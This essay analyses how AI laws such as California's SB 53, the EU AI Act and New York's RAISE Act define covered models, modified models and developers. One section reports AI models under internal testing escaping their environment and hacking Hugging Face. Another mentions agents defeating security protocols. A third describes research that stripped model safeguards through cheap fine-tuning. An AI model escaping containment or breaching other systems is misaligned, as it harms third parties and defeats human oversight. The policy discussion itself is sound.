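A fixed threshold can miss capable models if developers learn to train them with less compute. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) reported in October that outside analysts thought only a few models had been trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP but expected other leading companies to pass that threshold soon. It also noted that SB 53 would not cover the Chinese company DeepSeek's latest models, which American government tests had found far more vulnerable to hijacking than comparable models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

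This gap appears to include Anthropic, one of the leading American AI companies. In December 2026, its co-founder Sam McCandlish stated that most of the company's Claude models from that year had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. If so, most of them are not "frontier models" under SB 53, and the law doesn't require Anthropic to publish a transparency report when it releases them. This is strong evidence against using 10²⁶ FLOP alone to identify the frontier, because Anthropic has direct knowledge of its own training and the statement covers a whole year of models.

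The threshold may cover too many models. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, cites an Epoch AI projection of roughly 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Reaching 30 by 2027 would require fast growth, since Epoch AI estimates cited by CSIS put only three models above the threshold in May 2026. An increase is still plausible, because falling costs will let more companies afford a run of that size. Many of those models will be well behind the frontier by then, but their developers will still have to publish reports on them.

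Moving the threshold can't correct both of these errors. Raising it would exempt more ordinary models but miss more of the efficient ones, and lowering it would do the opposite.

### The Hugging Face incident

Another gap in SB 53 has little to do with the amount of compute. In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data. OpenAI disclosed the incident itself, but Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, writes that it fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules.

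*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. That threshold depends on what happened in an incident. The law addresses catastrophic risk, meaning mass casualties or at least a billion dollars in damage, and its definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or harm on that scale. Breaking into another company's systems doesn't necessarily involve any of these.

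A developer owes its main public report on a model only at release. OpenAI has asked California to extend the law to frontier models that are still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. The proposal would change what the duty applies to and which events developers must report, but the compute trigger could stay the same.

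### California's review

In September, Governor Newsom ordered a review of California's AI safety laws. *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026) refers to AI agents that had worked, sometimes together, to defeat companies' security protocols, and to people's apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI products.

The state's Government Operations Agency published the results on November 18, after consulting four outside experts. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists the main recommendations:

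- The state would set baseline safety standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment.
- Companies would report more types of safety incident and prepare verified plans for shutting down their models. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
- The state could cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

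These recommendations concern duties and powers. None of them replaces the 10²⁶ threshold, but they could make it less important. Testing throughout training would cover models like the ones that attacked Hugging Face, and standards for "all AI companies" would cover developers whose models fall below the threshold. But if lawmakers took that phrase literally, they would also regulate many small companies that the threshold now leaves out.

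The California Department of Technology must report on the definitions every year, with the first report due by January 1, 2027. It has to consider whether the term "frontier model" still applies to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". McCandlish's statement suggests that it no longer does. The department must also align its advice with any definition in federal law, as far as that is consistent with SB 53's purposes.

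It can only make recommendations. An early version of the bill would have let the attorney general adjust the definitions by regulation, but legislators removed that power while narrowing the bill, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. Changing the threshold therefore takes a new law. The European Commission can change its threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation.

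This difference matters because no fixed compute threshold is likely to last. The Institute for Law & AI still prefers training compute, combined with other measures, to thresholds based on the developer, because compute is clear, measurable and verifiable. But it expects any threshold to become obsolete and wants laws to make updates quick and easy. In SB 53, the California Legislature acknowledged that models behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

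### Capability triggers

A law could instead apply to any model that shows a dangerous ability in tests, such as giving substantial help to someone making a biological weapon. This would cover a dangerous model trained efficiently with less than 10²⁶ FLOP and exclude a large but harmless one. Most disputes over how to count compute would also become irrelevant, because test results don't depend on whether the developer generated its own data or abandoned a training branch.

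The main difficulty is that test results come too late to trigger any duty that applies before training. Testing also creates risk. For example, OpenAI's models broke out during an internal evaluation.

Developers can narrow this gap by testing checkpoints during training and by forecasting results from smaller runs. Caputo notes that a model's error rate falls quite predictably as compute and data increase, but particular abilities sometimes appear unexpectedly. A law that relied on forecasts alone would be weakest when a model turned out to be more dangerous than its developer had predicted.

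Tests can also underestimate a model's abilities, because the result depends on the instructions and tools that testers give the model. A user may later find a better combination without any further training. A regulator would have to decide how hard a developer must try to draw out an ability before reporting that the model lacks it.

### Thresholds that move with the frontier

A relative threshold rises automatically as the largest training runs grow. One version would be:

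threshold = chosen share × compute of the largest known run

If the threshold were one-tenth of the largest run, and that run used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the largest run grew fivefold in a year, the rate Epoch AI estimated for frontier training, the threshold would rise to 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It would still cover a small group of developers, while a fixed threshold might eventually cover hundreds.

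However, a model trained on 10²⁶ FLOP would be covered in the first year but not in the second, even though its abilities had stayed the same. Developers would also need to know the size of their competitors' largest runs, which companies often keep secret. A regulator could collect those figures privately and publish a new threshold each year, but that threshold would depend on the same company estimates and counting rules as a fixed one.

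Better training methods, by contrast, can be a reason to lower the threshold. If the compute needed to reach a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, an ability that first took 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP two years later. A threshold meant to cover every model with that ability would have to fall, while one meant to keep up with the most advanced models would rise. Legislators therefore have to choose whether to regulate the most advanced developers or every model above a certain level of danger. SB 53's instructions to the Department of Technology favour the first aim, although most of the law's concern with catastrophic harm fits the second.

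The Center for Data Innovation proposes that Congress direct the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly.

The AI Act already combines a fixed compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, which requires notice before training, with a definition of high-impact capabilities that changes as the most advanced models improve. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The heavier duties then begin only when the Commission informs the provider of its decision, and the model may already be on the market by that time.

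## When one model is built from another, who takes on the obligations?

Training compute is easiest to count when one developer does all the work, but many developers now start from a model that another company trained. Laws then have to specify whether these developers inherit the original model's compute and obligations. The EU generally makes a company responsible once it modifies a model using more than a third of the original compute. California's SB 53 is ambiguous on this point, and New York has dropped a provision that covered distilled models. Of these rules, only SB 53 can be read as adding up small successive changes by different companies, and only one reading of it supports this.

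### What a derived model inherits

Fine-tuning and further pretraining start from the parent's parameters and adjust them, so the new model keeps most of the parent's abilities and flaws. A merged model inherits from several parents. Distillation passes on behaviour but no parameters, and the developer of the new model (the "student") may have access to the original (the "teacher") only through an online service.

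| Method | What passes on | Compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Parameters and most abilities | Usually small |
| Further pretraining | Parameters and most abilities, with more new knowledge | Sometimes a large share of the original |
| Merging | Parameters of every parent | Almost none |
| Distillation | Behaviour that appears in the teacher's outputs | Generating the outputs and training the student |

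In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg also list changes that involve no training, such as new instructions or a link to a company's own documents. These can alter what users see but add no training compute.

A model built from another inherits its safeguards less reliably than its abilities. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but later training can undo this. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) got past the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data also weakened the safeguards, though by less. OpenAI could screen what customers sent to its fine-tuning service, but the developer of an open-weight model can't screen what people do with a downloaded copy. Because so little training can remove safeguards, a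 rule that measures modifications by their compute will miss some of the changes that matter most for safety.

### The European one-third rule

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is:

compute used for the modification > ⅓ × training compute of the original model

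Company A, from the earlier example, started with a model that Company B had trained on 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the threshold is 0.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Company A used about ten times that amount and would be a provider if it put the model on the EU market. Cursor would be too if, as it estimates, it used about three times as much compute as went into training the original Kimi model. The European Commission expects such cases to be exceptional and most fine-tuning to stay below the threshold.

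The threshold is relative because training on a given amount of text takes more compute with a larger model. If a modifier trains all of a model's parameters, the standard formula gives:

(6 × parameters × new tokens) ÷ (6 × parameters × original tokens) = new tokens ÷ original tokens

The parameters cancel out, so the test is roughly whether the modifier trained on more than a third as much text as the original developer. Company B's model was trained on 20 trillion tokens, so the threshold would be about 6.7 trillion.

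If a modifier doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of one of its own thresholds: 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the original model poses systemic risk, and 3.3 × 10²² FLOP if it doesn't. For a base model trained on 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the modifier's threshold is 6.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP if the modifier knows or can estimate that figure, and 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, one-twentieth as much, if not.

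Companies that build on a model can thus face a stricter rule if its developer keeps the training compute secret. The European Commission includes computing resources in the documentation that providers keep for the authorities, but its summary of what they must give downstream companies doesn't mention compute. Providers of models released before August 2, 2025, have until August 2, 2027, to comply with these documentation rules, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026).

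The duties of a new provider depend on the original model:

- For any general-purpose model, the modifier documents its changes, adopts a copyright policy for the data it added and publishes a summary of that data. If it is based outside the EU, it also appoints a representative there.
- If the original model poses systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too. The modifier must then notify the Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

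The Commission limits the documentation to the modification. A risk assessment is harder to limit this way, because a dangerous ability may come from the original and new training together.

### Who answers for smaller changes

Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that neither the Act nor the guidelines specify who is responsible for a modification below the threshold. The law firm infers that the original provider is responsible unless the modifier markets the model under its own name or trademark.

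Lawyers disagree about that exception. Hacker and Holweg would also treat branding as enough, so a company that offered a version of GPT-4 as "PromptCompany-GPT" would become its provider, but could avoid this by calling it "UnicornGPT". CMS's *General-purpose AI models* concludes that a company selling a product under its own brand, built on a modestly fine-tuned model, is responsible for the product as an AI system but takes on no additional duties for the model. The distinction between a model and the system around it may explain part of the disagreement, but a company selling a chatbot could reasonably be unsure which view applies.

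The Act is clearer about high-risk systems, such as recruitment tools. According to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), anyone whose modification results in a high-risk system may become its new provider, which can also affect the original provider's obligations.

Modifiers have no legal duty to inform the original provider, so Orrick recommends using contracts. A provider could require customers to report changes, allow audits and cover any fines that result from their breaches. This is practical for a company that licenses its model to known customers, but it works poorly for open-weight models, whose developers may not know who has downloaded them. The EU's exemptions for open-source models also depend on a licence that lets people modify the model freely, with only narrow safety restrictions allowed.

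When a customer fine-tunes a model through an online service, the customer supplies the data, but the original provider keeps the parameters and runs the training on its own machines. Under the guidelines, control over the parameters may be important in deciding which of them modified the model. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that later answers from the Commission's AI Office also refer to "operational control". The office has so far relied mainly on technical discussions with companies, so it may settle many of these cases without a public decision.

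### A chain of small changes

Suppose a developer trains a base model using 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Three unrelated companies then train it further, one after another, and each adds 0.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The table gives compute in units of 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Company | Total after its training | Its share of the base compute | Its share of the model it received | All additions as a share of the base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
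| First | 3.8 | 27% | 27% | 27% |
| Second | 4.6 | 27% | 21% | 53% |
| Third | 5.4 | 27% | 17% | 80% |

None of the three companies reaches the one-third threshold, whether officials compare its work with the base model or with the model it received. Together they have added 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than twice the amount that would make a single company a provider.

The European test refers to the compute used for "the modification", and nothing in the guidelines adds one company's modification to another's. Orrick finds that the guidelines don't specify whether to add up the three changes even if a single company made them all. It advises companies to keep a running total anyway, because the Act emphasises responsibility over a model's whole life. If the base developer made the changes itself, the Commission would count all the training as part of one model, so the same 5.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP can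 have different legal consequences depending on who performed it.

The gap grows if each company compares its work with the model it received. A company could then add just under a third every time, and after n steps the total would approach:

original compute × (4/3)ⁿ

Three such steps would raise the model's compute to about 2.4 times the original, or 7.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in this example, without creating a new provider.

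The result reverses if the base developer keeps its compute secret and nobody can estimate it. The base model is above 10²⁵ FLOP, so the substitute threshold is 0.33 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Each company has added more than twice that, so each becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk.

Adding up every change since the base model would close the gap, but it would put the second company over the threshold even though it had done no more than the first. A law could soften this by giving the company that crosses the threshold only a limited duty, such as retesting the model and notifying the regulator. Each company would document its own changes.

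European rules can also leave it unclear who must notify the Commission when a model exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold for systemic risk. A model's total includes the compute used to produce any parameters it starts from. If one company trains a base model with 0.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and another adds 0.2 × 10²⁵, the total is above the threshold. But the second company has added only 22% of the base model's compute, so under the indicative test it isn't a provider, and the first company's own model remains below the threshold.

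Merging models creates the same problem with almost no computing. Someone could average two models trained on 0.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP each and get a model whose training compute totals 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The one-third figure is only indicative, so the Commission could still decide that the merged model had changed significantly, but it would first have to find out about the merger.

### The fixed threshold in SB 1047

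The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which Governor Newsom vetoed, would have made a company the developer of a new covered model if it fine-tuned an existing covered model using at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, at a cost of more than $10 million.

For a base model just above 10²⁶ FLOP, this is about 30% of the original compute, close to the European figure. For a base model of 10²⁷ FLOP, it is only 3%, while the European threshold would be 3.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. As base models grow, a fixed threshold therefore covers changes that are smaller relative to the original compute.

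SB 1047's fine-tuning rule applied only if the base model was itself covered, which required more than 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million. The bill would not have covered any part of the chain above. It would not have covered Company A either, unless officials added its compute to Company B's when applying the main threshold.

The bill left more responsibility with the original developer than the European rules do. Before training a covered model, the developer had to plan how to test whether derivatives could cause critical harm and what risks later modifications could create, including the removal of safeguards. It also had to take reasonable care to stop derivatives from posing unreasonable risks. It had to be able to shut down derivatives only if it controlled them, so it didn't have to recall copies that other people had downloaded.

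Read literally, however, the definition of a derivative included a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Fine-tuning that removes safeguards can cost a tiny fraction of that. The developer would still have had to consider such changes in its tests, but the resulting model would not have been a "covered model derivative".

### The dispute over SB 53

SB 53 has no separate threshold for modifications. Its threshold of 10²⁶ operations covers both "the original training run" and later changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". The text does not specify whether the original run counts when another company performed it.

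In the Lawfare article *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, Curl (2025) says the law seems to include it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* also describes the count as cumulative, covering initial training and later modifications, but doesn't distinguish between one developer and several.

Curl's example is Airbnb, which makes extensive use of Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. If inherited compute counts, Airbnb might become a frontier developer by fine-tuning Qwen for customer service, and it is large enough to face SB 53's heavier duties. Such fine-tuning would normally add little compute, so this depends on the Qwen model's training compute already being close to or above 10²⁶ FLOP. Alibaba has not disclosed that figure, so neither Airbnb nor California could easily check.

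If inherited compute doesn't count, companies could offer models close to the frontier without coming under the law. Curl names Cursor, the legal AI company Harvey and the chatbot company Character.AI as firms that might do this by building on open-weight models.

Another part of SB 53 supports leaving inherited compute out of the count. The definition of a frontier developer, as quoted by the California Department of Technology, covers someone who has trained a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. Airbnb would not itself have used 10²⁶ operations, so on this reading its adapted model could be a frontier model without Airbnb being a frontier developer. The wording doesn't settle the matter, because a regulator could reply that the definition refers back to the threshold for models, which includes the original training run.

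The dispute affects some companies much more than others. If a company performed a share s of all the training, the two readings disagree when the model's total compute is between:

10²⁶ and 10²⁶ ÷ s

Cursor says it performed about three-quarters of the training for Composer 2. At that share, the readings give different results only when total training compute is between 10²⁶ and 1.33 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but for a company that performed 1% of the training, the range extends to 10²⁸ FLOP. Counting inherited compute therefore matters most for companies that do very little training, and many of these resemble Airbnb more than an AI developer.

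The reading also determines how SB 53 treats a chain. If every figure in the earlier example doubled, the base model would have 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and each company would add 1.6 × 10²⁵. The third company would bring the total to 1.08 × 10²⁶ and would be a frontier developer if inherited compute counted. Otherwise, nobody in the chain would be one.

Curl proposes a compromise that would count all the compute behind a model but limit the "frontier developer" category to companies with a substantial AI development business. That would include Google and Microsoft and exclude Airbnb. It handles the customer-service example well, but someone would have to define "substantial", and a company outside the AI business could still remove a model's safeguards. It also doesn't solve the problem of missing figures from companies such as Alibaba.

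Curl suggests that the Department of Technology adopt this definition, but the department can only recommend it to legislators. Unless base developers publish their compute figures, counting inherited compute also does badly on two of the factors the department must weigh: how early coverage can be determined and whether outsiders can verify it.

### Distillation under New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act originally covered some models made by distillation, which copies no parameters from the original model. According to a client alert on JD Supra, a model distilled from a frontier model was covered if its own compute cost more than $5 million. At Heim and Koessler's estimate of about $70 million for 10²⁶ operations, $5 million would buy about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, far below the main threshold.

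The provision still left out small companies. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the original law applied to developers that had spent more than $5 million on a single frontier model and more than $100 million on all their frontier models combined. A start-up that spent $6 million distilling its only frontier model would have been exempt.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments on March 27, 2026, that removed the distillation provision and adopted most of California's definition. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* describes the amended law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. New York will therefore have the same gap as California, because only the student's own compute will count towards its status under the law. A company that trained both models may still be covered because of the teacher, but a different company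 that used the teacher's outputs to train the student might have no duties.

There are at least two ways to bring distilled models back under regulation. Curl suggests that California may need to include the teacher's compute in the student's total. This would cover a capable student, but also a tiny model that only sorts emails, if its teacher was trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Hacker and Holweg would instead presume that a model distilled from one above a threshold has the relevant capabilities, unless evidence shows otherwise. Their approach suits distillation better because the email sorter's developer could present test results to avoid the heavier duties.

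Other methods have similar effects. The Center for Data Innovation points to pruning, which removes parts of a model, and quantisation, which stores its parameters with less precision. Both can produce a model that is cheaper to run and keeps much of the original's behaviour.

### Records and tests of descent

To apply rules to a model lineage, a regulator would need records of how its members relate. For each model, a register might include:

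- an identifier for the exact set of parameters
- its parent models and any teachers used for distillation
- the method, data and compute used at each step
- the company responsible for each step
- safety test results before and after the change.

Hacker and Holweg propose a database of general-purpose models and their modifications. It would need to record when a model has more than one parent, so that officials don't count a shared base model twice when someone merges two models built from it.

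A register also depends on honest entries. A company can identify a file with a hash, a short code calculated from its contents, but changing a single parameter produces a completely different hash. A hash can therefore confirm an exact copy but can't reveal an undeclared parent. Researchers have developed statistical tests to detect undeclared parents.

These tests can be very accurate when the tester has access to the models' parameters. Developers start training from random numbers, and traces of that starting point survive later training. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) looked for these traces in all 210 pairs of 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every pair that shared an origin. A simple version of the test can fail if someone deliberately rearranges a model's internal units, so the researchers also developed a version that withstands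 this.

Regulators may have to judge whether one model was built from another using only the models' outputs. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) presents a test that compares how often two models give the same response with how often unrelated models do. On benchmarks covering more than 600 models, the test found 80–90% of the derivatives, and 90–95% of the models it flagged were derivatives. The largest of these models had 4 billion parameters, so the error rates may not apply to frontier models.

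A base developer can improve the evidence by keeping good records. Models tend to remember text from late in training better than text from early on, so Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, tested whether a suspected derivative's memory matched the order of the base model's training data. Among more than 40 fine-tuned models with up to 12 billion parameters, all but six showed a match so strong that chance would produce it at most about once in 100 million. The method requires a record of the training order and a way to measure the probability the suspected model assigns to particular text.

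A fairly accurate test can still produce many false positives when derivatives are rare. Suppose a regulator screens 10,000 models, of which 500 descend from a particular base. A test that finds 85% of derivatives and wrongly flags 2% of other models would identify 425 derivatives, miss 75 and flag 190 unrelated models, so almost a third of the flagged models would not be derivatives. A positive result would justify asking for training records but would be weak grounds for a fine.

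None of these tests measures how much compute a modifier added or reconstructs every step in a chain. Distillation is even harder to trace, because the student usually starts from its own random parameters, so a test that compares parameters should show it as independent of the teacher. Similar outputs may suggest distillation, but two models can also produce similar outputs because they learned from the same text.

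### How far an upstream developer can answer for later changes

There is a practical case for putting duties on the base developer. Hacker and Holweg argue that it usually has the greatest technical ability to add safeguards and can do so at the lowest cost. One company can then add them to the base model, instead of many downstream companies each adding their own. But the base developer often won't know about later fine-tuning, as they also note, so it can't test the resulting models.

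They propose that the base developer test the original model on standard benchmarks and keep a copy, and that the modifier test the new version in the setting where people will use it. If the modified model causes harm, investigators can try the same request on the original. Another harmful answer would point to the base developer, and a harmless one would point to the modifier.

This comparison works well for a new fault, such as a false accusation that a model learned from the modifier's data. It is less fair when the modification removed a safeguard. The original model would refuse the harmful request and so pass the test, even if its developer knew that ten examples were enough to make it comply.

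Foreseeability is a better guide in that case. The Commission shifts responsibility for systemic risk after a large modification because the original provider can't reasonably foresee its effects. By the same reasoning, a base developer should answer for effects it can foresee, including the loss of safeguards through cheap fine-tuning. The developer can fine-tune its own model on harmful examples before release and measure what the model can then do. If the results are dangerous, it can withhold the parameters, which is much easier than recovering them later.

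A modifier should also have duties when a small change creates a new danger. Hacker and Holweg give the example of fine-tuning a powerful model on hate speech. This might use far less than a third of the original compute, so they would combine the compute threshold with an assessment of whether the change introduces or increases risks. They would offer simpler compliance to small companies but keep them liable for harm. Modifiers would have to assess the risks before knowing whether the heavier duties applied, so even a hobbyist might need at least a short checklist.

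## Should the company be regulated instead of the model?

Rules on training runs and modified models require officials to decide what counts as one model and whose computing went into it. A law could avoid many of these questions by applying to companies above a certain size, whatever they train. This approach works well for identifying the largest developers and for duties that aren't tied to a particular model, such as vetting staff. It works less well when the companies behind a model are linked by contracts rather than ownership, and it leaves out small developers whose models are dangerous. American state laws and the main federal proposals of 2026 use both the company and the model as regulated units.

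### The case for an entity-based rule

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that laws on the most advanced AI should apply to large developers, not to particular models or uses. Dean Ball is a policy analyst who has since joined OpenAI, and Ketan Ramakrishnan is a law professor. Their argument has three main premises:

1. The risk comes from everything a developer does, and only partly from the properties of any one model.
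2. Measurable stand-ins for a model's danger, above all training compute, go out of date quickly.
3. The leading companies and their spending change more slowly than the models do.

They support the first premise with failures that no rule about models would address. A developer might guard a valuable training method so poorly that a foreign government steals it and builds powerful models of its own. It might hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart, which tests of each model alone could miss. For example, one might be a highly capable agent with no secret knowledge of biological weapons, and the other a much weaker model that has such knowledge. The Hugging Face hack of July 2026 shows that a developer's internal activity can cause harm, since OpenAI was still testing the models involved.

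The main evidence for the second premise is o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that beat many larger ones at mathematics and coding. Its training almost certainly used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in SB 1047. Models of this kind also improve when they compute for longer before answering, and a count of training compute doesn't include that. Anthropic later disclosed that most of its 2026 models stayed below 10²⁶ operations, which is stronger evidence because it covers a year of models from a leading developer.

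A trigger based on dangerous capabilities would avoid that problem, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think it would reward developers for not looking for them. A company that found a dangerous ability in its model would take on new duties, while one that missed it by running fewer tests would stay exempt.

Regulating models by training compute also raises a problem beyond counting operations. A model above the threshold might design a more efficient architecture, which the developer then uses to train a new model below the threshold. A law based on compute would have to specify whether the new model is regulated like the first, and whether it matters how much people contributed to the design. A law that regulates the company wouldn't have to settle either question, because the same developer trained both models.

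The third premise is only partly convincing. The leading companies may stay much the same from year to year, but their spending doesn't. A start-up that spends $250 million on AI and doubles that every year will reach $1 billion in two years, so a fixed spending threshold also goes out of date. It is still easier to correct than a compute threshold, because legislators without technical training can follow companies' spending more easily than changes in training methods.

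### What triggers the law and what it covers

The sample text in the Carnegie paper would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or who plans to in the current one. Including planned spending lets the law apply before a developer has spent the money. The figure is illustrative, and a law could instead count only spending on computing.

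Ball and Ramakrishnan distinguish this trigger from the duties that follow. Either can concern the model or the company, which gives four combinations:

| | Duties about particular models | Duties about the whole company |
|---|---|---|
| **Model trigger** | Anyone who trains a model above 10²⁶ FLOP must test and report on it | Anyone who trains a model above 10²⁶ FLOP must vet staff and protect training methods |
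| **Company trigger** | Anyone who spends over $1 billion must report on each release | Anyone who spends over $1 billion must vet staff and protect training methods |

They prefer a company trigger with company-wide duties, but accept that a model trigger with such duties could be a sensible intermediate step. The argument about stolen secrets and sabotage supports company-wide duties, but it doesn't show that company size should trigger them, since a law could require background checks at any firm that has trained one very large model. The case for a company trigger therefore depends on the other two premises.

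Duties that apply to the whole company also avoid the question of when a modified model becomes a new one. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach, a developer might have to regularly disclose any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in the models it is training, storing or running. Between those reports, it might have to disclose major decisions likely to substantially increase capabilities or risks. These duties would apply whether the company called the result a new model, an update or a new product.

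They leave open how strict the duties should be. The lightest version would require only disclosure. A stricter one might require a chief risk officer who reports to the board, and the strictest could resemble nuclear regulation, with licences and continuous inspections.

Proponents of regulating the company cite finance as their main precedent. A failure in a bank's procedures can quickly make a safe product risky, so regulators supervise the bank as well as what it sells. Drug regulators concentrate on each product, because a manufacturer's actions rarely make a drug more dangerous after it leaves the factory. A model that a company runs on its own servers resembles the bank's product, while an open-weight model is closer to the drug because the developer has little control over downloaded copies. For open-weight models, supervising the company would therefore help most before it releases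 the weights.

A spending trigger replaces the problem of counting operations with the problem of counting money. A developer might spend $700 million on researchers and experiments and $500 million on a cluster that it uses equally for training and serving customers. Its AI development spending is $1.2 billion if the whole cluster counts and $950 million if only the training half does. Accountants are used to dividing shared costs, but companies don't normally report "general-purpose AI development" as a separate item, so the law would need a rule for assigning shared costs to it.

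### Company thresholds in state law

Under California's SB 53, a "large frontier developer" must have a model above 10²⁶ operations and, counting its affiliates, meet the $500 million revenue test, according to Counsel Stack's copy of the definitions. A company with $50 billion in revenue has no duties under the law unless it has a model above that threshold. If a company has such a model but only $100 million in revenue, just the lighter duties apply.

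New York's amended RAISE Act replaces its original spending test with the same revenue test. Illinois has followed with SB 315. AEI describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

Revenue is easier to check than AI spending, but it is a worse guide to what a company can build. A laboratory that has raised $3 billion from investors and sells nothing would avoid the heavier duties in California, although it would easily meet the $1 billion spending threshold. A travel company such as Airbnb could face those duties after fine-tuning a large model, if the compute used to train the original model counts. The revenue test is also based on the previous year's revenue, so a developer whose revenue rises from $200 million in 2026 to $3 billion in 2027 doesn't become a large frontier developer until January 2028.

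Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and supported its exemptions, arguing that start-ups and smaller companies are less likely to develop powerful models and shouldn't bear unnecessary burdens. The prediction about capability will become less reliable if training gets cheaper, but the concern about burdens will remain a reason to exempt small companies from expensive audits even if their models improve.

The state laws are still new. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), published just over a year after California enacted SB 53, still lists which companies the policy should cover among the design choices California faces. It describes the law as a way to produce evidence, in which companies design and disclose their own safety practices and government bodies check their claims. Covering the wrong companies would also limit what the state learns about the risks.

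The Carnegie report calls SB 53 a critical first step but says that California needs a stronger system for testing models and enough information about serious incidents. AEI likewise considers mandatory transparency the right starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. That pace of change is a good reason to keep the duties flexible, but it doesn't help with the trigger for them, which is a fixed number in every version discussed here. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) advised California to add tiers, exemptions and more than one definition to any compute threshold.

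### The federal proposals of 2026

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports it would have overridden certain state AI laws for three years. *The Best AI Bill Congress Hasn't Introduced Yet*, a section-by-section reading of the 269-page draft, says the sponsors released it to collect comments before introducing a bill.

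In July, Reps. Jay Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a stand-alone bill drawn from the frontier AI provisions of a larger draft (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). The bill's requirements depend on the size of the developer, according to Obernolte's office (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

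The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and adds two tiers based on company size. Officials would add up the revenue and AI development spending of a developer and its affiliates over the preceding 36 months, and repeat the calculation every month. Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out the duties, each tier adding to the one before:

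| Tier | Company test over 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | None | Publish a report on each new or substantially modified model and report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework, register, have an annual outside audit and report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use |
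| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Give a licensed outside body continuing access to assess the company's governance and safety measures |

The lower spending threshold averages about $333 million a year, a third of the figure in the Carnegie paper. Counting spending over three years makes it harder to avoid the threshold by delaying purchases from December to January. The bill counts spending whether the company treats it as an immediate expense or spreads it over several years, so a company can't avoid the threshold by switching between the two. It doesn't specify how to divide the cost of chips that a company uses for both training and serving customers.

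Requiring both revenue and spending deals with some of California's awkward cases. A travel company that fine-tunes a large model would count as a large developer only if it had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. But the laboratory with $3 billion and no sales would still avoid the heavier duties, because it would fail the revenue test.

The bill would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce raise the compute and money thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. That protects small companies as costs fall and revenues grow. But the Under Secretary also could not cover an efficient model below 10²⁶ FLOP, even from a company with $10 billion in revenue, unless the company had another model above the threshold. Even then, the reporting duties would apply only to the larger model.

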